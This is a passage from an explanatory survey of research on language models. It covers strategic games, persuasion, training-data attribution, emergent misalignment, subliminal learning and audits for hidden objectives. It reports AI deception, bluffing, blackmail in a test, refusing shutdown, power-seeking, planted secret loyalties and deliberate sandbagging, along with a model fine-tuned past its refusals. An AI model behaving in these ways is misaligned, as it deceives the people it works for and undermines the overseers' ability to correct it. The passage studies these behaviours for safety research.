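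Newer models still have trouble with changed payoffs. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six recent models on matching pennies, in which one player (Row) wants the two choices to match and the other (Column) wants them to differ. In one version, Row's prize for playing Top when Column plays Left rises from $20 to $80, and every other prize stays at $10 or $20. It is tempting for Row to play Top more often. But Row's best protection against a clever opponent is a mixture that gives Column no reason to prefer either side. If Row plays Top with probability $q$, Column's expected winnings from Left and Right must be equal:

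$$10q + 20(1-q) = 20q + 10(1-q), \quad \text{so } q = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Row's own prize does not appear in this equation, so the bigger prize should make no difference to Row. But when the top prize was eight times the lowest and the models could reason first, all six chose Top at least 95% of the time. An opponent who expected this could choose Right and win nearly every time.

In the human experiment that Foster copied, 96% of people also chose Top. The models may have learned this habit from human writing or made the same mistake independently, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. But the results show that a model can know the textbook version of matching pennies and still get the answer wrong when the prizes change.

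### Bluffing in a nuclear crisis

In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one it announced. The models sometimes signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack, and reasoned about how the other side would interpret the signal. No model chose to give in or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

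This proves that the models can bluff when a game allows it. Payne describes the deception as spontaneous, but the game required models to assess their opponent's intentions and credibility before every move, which may have encouraged it. The design also drew on published theories of nuclear strategy that were very probably covered in the models' training data, and unlike Bin Tareaf and Foster, Payne did not change the rules to separate recall from reasoning.

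Deadlines reversed the models' ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against other models without a deadline, but only a third with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Each model played only 12 games against its rivals, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, anyone who tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have badly underestimated it.

### Why failure proves less than success

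A success proves that a model can do something under the conditions of the test, but a failure has many possible explanations besides a missing ability. In the experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues, for example, 835 people read texts on ten divisive issues, and the texts written by GPT-4 changed opinions no more than neutral texts did. The same model had been persuasive in Salvi and colleagues' debates. One likely reason for the difference is that the readers could not reply. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found GPT-4o 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single message.

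A model may also refuse to persuade. Dalmiere and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that someone had already altered to refuse less often, but it still declined to make texts more persuasive. They trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied, and further training on persuasive arguments then made its texts more effective. By contrast, the four commercial models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) agreed to persuade people in every conversation.

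Small features of a test can hide an ability too. Qwen3-32B solved about 1% of Nie and colleagues' unnamed games, but only 8% of its answers were in the required format, so the score is weak evidence of how well it reasons. When Foster told models to choose a letter with a stated probability, such as 25%, none did so reliably until they could use a random-number tool. In one of Bin Tareaf's tests, groups of agents running on Llama 3.1 never agreed on a shared name for something until he gave them self-interested personalities, after which they always agreed.

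Further training can make a model succeed at a task it used to fail, but then it is harder to tell what the original model could do. Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on solved games with two or three options per player. Its success rate on games with five options rose from 2% to 61%, so it must have learned something more general than the answers to its training games. But the training may have taught it a new method instead of bringing out one it already had. The reward model in the persuasion trial is better evidence of a hidden ability, because it only chose among replies the language model could already write.

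Even a success may show a narrower ability than it seems to. Foster tested Gemma 4 as Row in the version of matching pennies where both players should choose each option half the time. The model chose whichever option came first in all 1,440 replies. Because Foster had put Top first half the time, the model picked Top in exactly half of its replies, which looked like perfect random play.

### Where behaviour and internal evidence agree and differ

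*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) compared the two kinds of evidence in the prisoner's dilemma, without naming the game to the model. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 played 250 games against five types of opponent. After each sentence of its written reasoning, the researchers asked it to identify the opponent and choose a move, and recorded the probability it gave each answer. The model generally settled on an opponent before a move, and it usually played better when it identified the opponent correctly.

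The reasoning also showed how mistakes arose, whereas the moves alone would have shown only that the model retaliated too much. Some opponents copied the model's previous move, and the model would have done better by cooperating with them. In 94.6% of the rounds where it finally misidentified such an opponent, it had earlier identified the opponent correctly and then abandoned that answer.

In other games, the model chose well for the wrong reason. When opponents played at random, it identified this only 26% of the time, yet it gave the best move an average probability of 87%. The best reply to random play is constant defection, which is also the model's usual choice under uncertainty. The researchers also applied the J-lens, which showed concepts such as exploitation and punishment that did not appear in the model's written reasoning.

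What a model knows about its listener may have little effect on how well it persuades them. Jaipersaud and colleagues' probes could detect a listener's personality in Llama's activations, but in the large UK trial, giving models personal information increased persuasion by less than half a point. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The blackmail test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a clearer case of disagreement. The model attempted blackmail only after researchers suppressed its recognition of the test, so without access to its internals they would have recorded no attempts.

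## Tracing a model's contents to the text it was trained on

When a model bluffs in a simulated crisis or changes a voter's mind, its answer does not show whether it repeated a passage from its training text, applied a general method or imitated a character. Knowing which documents led to the answer would help to distinguish these. The most direct test would be to remove a document, retrain the model and compare the two versions. Doing this for each of several billion documents would be too expensive, so researchers estimate the result, search the text for matches, or remove a whole subject at once.

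### Estimating the effect of one document

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if its developers added one more copy of a document to the training text. Statisticians devised the method in the 1970s, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The estimate for a document $z$ is

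$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$$

Here $f$ is the log-probability of the model's answer. The last factor is the gradient of the loss on the document, which gives the direction training on it would push the parameters. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the current parameters. Where it curves steeply, one more document moves the parameters less, because the rest of the training text holds them in place. The first factor converts the movement into a change in $f$.

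Suppose a model had only one parameter, with a document gradient of −2, a curvature of 4 and an answer gradient of 0.3. The influence would be $-0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times (-2) = 0.15$, so one more copy of the document would make the answer about 16% more probable.

$H$ has an entry for every pair of parameters, so for a model with 52 billion parameters it has about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and replaces each layer's part of $H$ with two much smaller matrices, one describing the activations entering the layer and the other the gradients at its output. EK-FAC then corrects the scale along each of the main directions. In tests it was about as accurate as an older method and orders of magnitude faster. Calculating a gradient for every candidate document still took a lot of computation, so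 they searched only part of the training text, typically at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each.

### Larger models and more abstract influences

In one example, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages included one on colonial churches and one on Israeli politics, which happened to contain words such as "existing" and "continue". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. Both were about wanting to survive, though neither shared many words with the assistant's answer.

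The same thing happened when a user proposed that the assistant's "helpfulness module" and "harmlessness module" take turns making concessions. The assistant replied that this would encourage a "race to the bottom". The smaller model's top passage contained that phrase in an argument about parody and misinformation, while the larger model's top passage discussed how to design goals for AI agents.

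Grosse and colleagues also looked at answers in which the assistant played a power-seeking AI. The influential passages were mostly articles about the dangers of powerful AI, and hardly any contained complex plans. They take this as weak evidence that the model was imitating descriptions of such systems rather than planning. The evidence is weak because a general ability to plan might come from so many documents that none would rank highly.

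Single documents rarely had much influence. For the eight questions whose scores the researchers plotted, few scores exceeded 0.1, which means that another copy of the document would make the answer about 11% more probable. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. But for famous quotations, the top passages always contained the quotation itself.

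Word order had a surprisingly large effect on a sentence's influence. The researchers invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured the influence of different ways of writing it. Sentences that put the office before the name had a strong influence on a question that used the same order. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the office from the sentence made no further difference. A catalogue that recorded only the facts stated in each document would not capture this effect of word order.

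### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to compare recalling a fact with working something out. They asked each of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. They then ranked 5 million documents from the pretraining text by their influence on each answer.

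For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The documents that influenced mathematical answers often showed how to do the same kind of calculation with other numbers. For example, code or equations for calculating the slope of a line appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

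The sample held only about 2.5 billion tokens, so it might have missed rare documents that contained the mathematical answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents in the sample that contained steps of the answer but did not rank among the most influential.

If bargaining works like these calculations, many documents recording other negotiations would influence a model's counter-offer, and none of them would need to contain that offer. But the experiment covered only arithmetic, slopes and simple equations, which have clear right answers in a way that negotiations don't.

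### How reliable the estimates are

Ruis and colleagues checked their method on a smaller scale by removing influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retraining the model. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data.

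A document can also rank highly for an irrelevant reason. An account of a poker game might influence a model's answer about bluffing because both mention money. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested whether influential pretraining documents have the property that researchers are trying to trace. On average they were relevant, but they did not always have the property, and the results varied with the model's size, the property and the version of the method. Researchers can instead rank documents by the words they share with the answer, which takes much less computation. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25, a standard text-search formula of this kind, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and does worse on others.

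A more basic limit of the approximation is that it describes only small changes around the finished model. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect it to miss events such as the formation of a complex circuit. A document that helped form a circuit early in training could still score near zero. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) addresses part of this problem by tracing interpretable parts of a model, instead of its answers, to training data. It then changes the data to check the effect on circuit formation.

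Grosse and colleagues took many of their answers from a finished assistant but calculated the influences on smaller base models, which had not gone through post-training. Their results therefore help explain how a model could become able to give a response, but not why the assistant gave that response instead of another.

### Searching for exact matches

Searching for identical wording avoids these approximations and can cover the whole corpus. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that compares the answers of the open OLMo models with all their training text. For the largest of the three models it supports, that text contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including post-training data.

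The tool uses an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. It can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions. For each starting point in an answer, the tool finds the longest run of words that also appears in the corpus. It keeps the runs made up of the rarest combinations of tokens, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by their similarity to the conversation. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

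In one example, a model wrote a Tolkien-style story containing the words "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same words in a piece of Hobbit fan fiction. In another, a step in a model's solution to a competition math problem appeared word for word in that model's post-training data.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer. The model might have learned the phrase from another copy, put it together from common words, or learned the fact from a document that states it differently. Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to English questions in influential documents in Spanish or Portuguese, which a search for the English wording would miss.

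The lack of a match is just as hard to interpret. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace worked well on very short passages, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it did much worse than a method designed to handle such changes. Each new name broke up the matching text, and the remaining fragments appeared in many other documents. A sales tactic copied from a book but applied to a different product would presumably be at least as hard to trace.

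### How much text a model can hold

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation by compression. A trained model holds information about a passage if having the model makes it possible to store that passage in fewer bits. Some of the saving may come from general knowledge of English, so the first experiments used models trained on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn.

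Each random sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so encoding it took 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in all. If a trained model could encode the sequence in 4 bits, it must have memorised the other 700. With more training sequences, the total a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average number of bits memorised per parameter only from 3.51 to 3.83.

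One of Meta's Llama 3 models has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be

$$8 \times 10^{9} \times 3.6 = 28.8 \times 10^{9} \text{ bits} = 3.6 \text{ gigabytes}$$

At four bytes per token, the training text takes up about 60,000 gigabytes. If it compressed as well as Wikipedia did with Chinchilla, to 8.3% of its original size, it would still take up about 5,000 gigabytes. The model could hold less than 0.1% of the compressed text.

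The exact capacity is uncertain because the random-token experiments used models with at most 20 million parameters and other methods give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives 2 to 4 bits per parameter, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 with a different set-up. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model could hold only 4 gigabytes.

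When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised less of each passage once the text exceeded their capacity, and they began to do better on new text. The researchers suggest that a model that can no longer store passages separately has to share information between them. This fits the finding by Grosse and colleagues that typical answers depend on many documents. The decline in memorisation also makes tracing harder for outsiders, who sometimes test whether a passage was in the training text by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. For models with at least 100 training tokens per parameter, Morris and colleagues predict that this test does no better than chance on an average passage.

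### Whole books

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Llama 3 and later models had memorised very large parts of some books, including works by Lewis Carroll, F. Scott Fitzgerald and J.K. Rowling. For some books, the amount was ten times what the researchers had expected in the worst case. They also reconstructed one highly memorised book. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models and recovered four whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They mostly reported the most successful run for each book and model, so the results show what is possible rather than typical.

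These findings are consistent with the capacity limit. At the same compression rate as before, a book of 100,000 tokens needs about 33 kilobytes, so 3.6 gigabytes would hold about 100,000 books if the model stored nothing else. Famous books also tend to appear in a corpus many times, as copies, extracts and quotations, whereas Morris and colleagues carefully removed duplicates from their text.

A book recovered from a model is the clearest link between the model's contents and a particular text, since a model could hardly produce a whole novel by chance. But it is unclear which copy the model learned from. Reciting a book also doesn't show that the model has learned to do what the book describes, such as swindling people.

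### Removing a subject before training

To show that text causes an ability, researchers can train two models that differ only in their training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on the subject. The strictest filter removed every pretraining document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. The researchers replaced the removed text so that all the models trained on the same amount.

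Always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing, although they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They were also slow to acquire the missing knowledge later, even over 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

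This is much stronger evidence of cause than an influence score or a match, but it does not identify which of the removed documents mattered. The filtered models could still answer the questions when given a passage containing the answer, so filtering had removed facts but left the ability to use them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. This did less damage to other abilities for the same loss of medical ability. Filtering tokens also worked better in larger models. In the largest, it slowed progress on medical text as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computation would have.

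O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. They point to earlier experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. If they are right, filtering might remove the details of a famous fraud without making a model less likely to deceive.

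### Training on stories about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether training text can affect a model's tendencies. They trained four models of the same size as O'Brien's, varying only the text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In the third model's documents, AI systems behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and in the fourth's they behaved well.

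The models then answered 4,174 questions in which an AI must choose between two actions. The bad choice usually offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The researchers based some questions on articles and wrote artificial documents about the same situations. They based the rest on textbooks and wrote no matching documents for those. The base models made the bad choice this often:

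| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook results are more informative because the added documents did not cover those situations. Stories of good behaviour still had a large effect there, while stories of bad behaviour had none. Adding good examples also worked better than removing the existing discussion, which would be hard to explain if the models only copied the AI behaviour they had seen most often in ordinary text.

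Some of the effect survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made the bad choice 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on bad examples, which had done worse than that model before post-training, did better than it afterwards. The effect of documents on a base model may therefore be a poor guide to their effect on the assistant.

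Tice and colleagues trained only one model on each mixture, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than carrying out a deception.

### Persuasion, strategy and subjects nobody has named

Tice and colleagues' experiment is the closest to one on strategy, because its questions cover deception and power-seeking. But it tested what a model would choose, not how well it could plan or bluff. No published experiment seems to have removed persuasive or strategic writing from pretraining and measured what the model could no longer do.

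Dalmiere and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on persuasive text after pretraining, which made it modestly more persuasive, by 0.30 standard deviations. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmless persuasion, then tested it on other subjects without asking it to persuade anyone. Its rate of attempted persuasion on conspiracy theories rose from 23% to 59%. These experiments show that persuasive text can change a model's behaviour, but not where its original ability to persuade came from.

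A removal experiment would be difficult because persuasion occurs in writing on many subjects. A list of technical terms can be used to find most documents about a branch of biology, but people try to persuade one another in novels, film reviews, court judgments and advertisements. A model trained without any of these would differ from the original in many other ways, so a drop in persuasiveness would be hard to interpret.

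Making an inventory this way is also difficult because researchers have to name a subject before removing it, describe it well enough for a program to find it, and prepare a test of what the model has lost. O'Brien and colleagues could start from more than 24,000 documents and an existing set of test questions, but researchers would have neither for an ability that nobody has thought of.

Removing every subject in turn would not solve this. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, so removing 1,000 subjects one at a time would take 20 million hours. If two subjects taught the same ability, removing either one alone might have no visible effect. Testing every pair would take about 10 billion hours, for models far smaller than the leading ones, and would still cover only the subjects on the list. Even a complete list would not be enough, because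 models can also pick up traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits.

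## Traits and abilities discovered only after training

Developers test a new model for the behaviours they have thought of. Since 2025, researchers have found several traits that nobody had anticipated, often by training a model on narrow data and then asking it about other topics.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, some of its answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The educational examples are the more informative control,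 because the model still learned to write insecure code and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, then had it answer eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Another model graded between 17% and 35% of the answers as misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good answers in the same fields.

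Eight questions are a narrow basis for a claim about a model's character. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 questions outside the training subject and found similar rates, with 27% for a model fine-tuned on medical data, 35% for one on financial data and 27% for one on sports data. *Position* (2026), a critique of this line of research, fine-tuned models on harmless statements of aesthetic or scatological preference and found that 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers, respectively, were misaligned. An earlier study had found only 4.0% after training on insecure code. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything from the malice in its training data. The rates of 17% to 35% are stronger evidence because they come with matched controls.

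*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the result for code and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, personal finance and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of these subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank, then starting a Ponzi scheme.

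### The "toxic persona" feature

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million dictionary entries on some of the model's pretraining text. They compared each entry's average activity before and after fine-tuning on bad answers and kept the 1,000 entries whose activity had risen most. They then added each entry's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o and ended up with ten that produced misaligned answers without making the model incoherent.

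Of the ten features, the one with the most control over misalignment responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also rose more in every misaligned model in the comparison than in any aligned one. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

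Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious. When developers train it on wrong answers, strengthening a malicious character is an easy way to make those answers more probable. The same character would also recommend robbing a bank, so the model becomes more likely to recommend that too. Their reinforcement learning experiments support this explanation. The model still became misaligned when it received only a score for each answer, which seems too little information to create a malicious character from nothing.

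This does not establish that villains in the training text created the feature, because Wang and colleagues interpreted it using open collections of web pages and chats rather than the text GPT-4o had trained on. To investigate where such features come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated similar features in open models. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and much mockery, but they didn't know whether the models had trained on these documents.

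Fine-tuning on the documents themselves produced little misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. But when Gemma 3 27B was trained on questions and answers that GPT-4o mini had written with the documents as inspiration, the rate rose to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers inspired by random documents. So the subject matter contributes, but apparently only when it is written as an assistant's answer or in a model's own phrasing, and the experiment does not show which of these matters. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role instead of teaching the model a new one. The direct test would be to remove the documents before pretraining, which they could not afford.

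Someone could have listed all 2.1 million dictionary entries, including this one, without knowing that training on insecure code would activate it.

### Persona selection and its rivals

Anthropic researchers generalise this explanation in a post called *The persona selection model*. They start from the simulators account of base models and add that post-training selects and refines one character, called the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. Each training example serves as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. If $x$ is a request and $y$ the answer in the training data, the odds that the Assistant is malicious change as follows:

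$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{helpful} \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})} \times \frac{P(y \mid x, \text{malicious})}{P(y \mid x, \text{helpful})}$$

If the odds that a programmer is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as a helpful one to leave a security flaw, three flawed answers make the odds even. If the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of programmer would have written it, so the odds would not change. That would explain why training on insecure code presented as educational did no harm. Developers now use this idea in a safeguard called inoculation prompting, rewording training requests so that an undesirable answer looks like obedience.

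A perfect reasoner doing this arithmetic would be certain, after thousands of flawed answers, that the Assistant was malicious, yet the fine-tuned models still gave acceptable answers most of the time. The Anthropic researchers themselves think it goes too far to treat fine-tuning as nothing more than updating on evidence. They also allow that a model may have several characters at once, some malicious and others only sarcastic, and that the conversation influences which one appears.

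Persona selection accounts for some odd results. After researchers trained a language model to use archaic names for birds, it began answering other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by claiming that the United States had 38 states. There is also evidence from inside Claude Opus 4.5, where a feature for holding back one's true thoughts was active both when the model failed to reveal something it knew and when it processed stories about characters who hide their feelings. But representations that a model reuses from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than those it forms later. If so, the evidence so far makes persona selection look like a more complete explanation than it is.

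Other researchers explain emergent misalignment differently. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes it to the erosion of earlier safety training. This can't fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues also produced it in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. It proposes testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while forcing it to keep answering questionnaires in character as it did before. If the Assistant still became misaligned, that would show that fine-tuning can select a harmful character without damaging the model's ability to keep characters distinct.

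*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) broadly supports persona selection, but points to two accounts that don't involve personas. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This suggests that much of the outcome depends on what was already in the model, but it does not show that the model already contained a character. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that persona selection also does not predict how coherent the new character will be.

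The most important question for an inventory is whether a model has aims that belong to none of its characters. The Anthropic researchers leave this open and describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent (a "shoggoth", after the monsters in H.P. Lovecraft's stories) that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism for choosing characters. For example, a model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to detect when a user is bored and switch to a livelier character. Even a complete description of every character would omit the aim of keeping people talking, because no character would have it.

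### Preferences passed on through numbers

A careful reader could object to the training data behind emergent misalignment, but the data in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, look harmless. Researchers give a "teacher" model hidden instructions, for example to love owls, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers in the right format, then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the remaining replies without the hidden instructions. The student often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

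How often a student model picks up its teacher's trait depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences generated by a teacher model that favored cats. When they adjusted all of the student's parameters, it named the cat 3% of the time. When they used LoRA, a common shortcut that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them, the figure reached 87%. That addition had rank 1, the smallest possible, which means each of the model's matrices could change in only one independent direction.

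Nief, Fu and colleagues had concluded from similar comparisons in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA, strongest at middle ranks and absent when all parameters were trained. When Feng and colleagues chose a suitable learning rate for each rank, they found that the peak at middle ranks disappeared and the effect fell steadily as rank rose. Training all parameters could also transmit the preference, but it needed far more data. This fits their broader finding that restricting how freely a student model can change strengthens the transfer, although developers often use such restrictions to prevent side effects.

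Nief and colleagues found that the effect can depend on context. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, under instructions that called the Qwen model ChatGPT. When the test used the same instructions, 97.9% of the model's answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. The figure was 13.0% with no instructions and 0.9% with instructions that called it Qwen. A tester who had used either of those other set-ups could easily have missed the preference, so a failed test does not prove that a trait is absent. The result can also depend on the question. Feng and colleagues found that many student models gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal but kept mentioning the teacher's animal in answers to everyday requests, such as one for a short story.

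Researchers disagree about the mechanism. One proposal is that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers, because the model's representations of them overlap. Another is that the information is in the few places where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different digits. A third is that the hidden instructions act like a single direction in the teacher's activations, which the student then learns. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) supports the third. The paper biased the teacher by adding a direction to its activations, and part of that direction reappeared in the student at the same layers.

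### What reading the data can miss

The numbers contain information about the teacher's preference for cats, though nobody could find it by reading them. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) measured how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct predicted such data under different instructions. The average loss fell from 0.516 with the model's usual instructions to 0.410 with the ones the teacher had received ("You love cats", and so on). They also proved that, under ideal conditions, no other instructions would fit the data as well. An auditor could in theory find the hidden preference by trying every possible instruction and keeping the one with the lowest loss.

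There are far too many possible instructions to try them all, so Hu and colleagues kept the model's parameters fixed and put 128 adjustable lists of numbers where the instructions normally go. They trained these lists to predict the data, then asked the model to repeat its instructions in words. It often gave a vague answer or misunderstood the request, so they built up a reply one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predicted the data. In 18 of 20 runs across four animals, the resulting reply named the right animal. GPT-5.4-mini never named the right animal when it was shown samples of the data and asked to suggest instructions over many rounds.

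The method sometimes found the preference in data that had not passed it on to a student, so a positive result does not prove that a model trained on the data has the trait. The preference was also easy to find because one teacher with one preference had written all 10,000 examples, whereas a pretraining corpus mixes the work of many writers and models. Subliminal learning works best between models that share a base, and outsiders cannot tell from OpenAI's public summary whether GPT-6 Astra picked up any trait from the earlier GPT models that wrote some of its training text.

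A related effect, called phantom transfer, can occur even between different models. The teacher model answers ordinary requests, and filters remove every answer that seems to refer to its preference. Later checks found that people and language models could often spot subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers, so some traits that seem hidden have only been poorly filtered. Reading the data still helps to find those traits. To inspect the number sequences, people need help from a model, preferably the one that the data will train.

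### Searching for a planted objective

Auditing exercises test whether investigators can find a trait when they know only that something may be wrong. In the best-known one, from 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting its graders' biases. Of four teams, the three that could examine the model's parameters and training data discovered the objective, and the one that could only send the model prompts did not.

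With only four teams and one model, this test shows that such audits can work but does not measure how often they do. *AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, that it does not disclose when asked. An AI investigator searched for the behaviours with different sets of tools, and the most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model being tested. A behaviour was easier to find when the model had learned it from artificial documents than when it had learned it from examples of the behaviour. Extra training against disclosure made the search harder still.

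*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a search for models that deliberately underperform on tests. With only ten models and one team of investigators, the study was too small to estimate a detection rate. Sparse autoencoders and probes looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after learning which models had been underperforming deliberately.

Even a reliable detection rate for planted traits would not reveal how many others a model has. Proofreaders have a method that shows why. Suppose an editor slips 20 extra misprints into a book and a proofreader finds 15 of them, along with 30 that were already there. The proofreader's success rate is 75%, so the book probably had about

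$$30 \times \frac{20}{15} = 40$$

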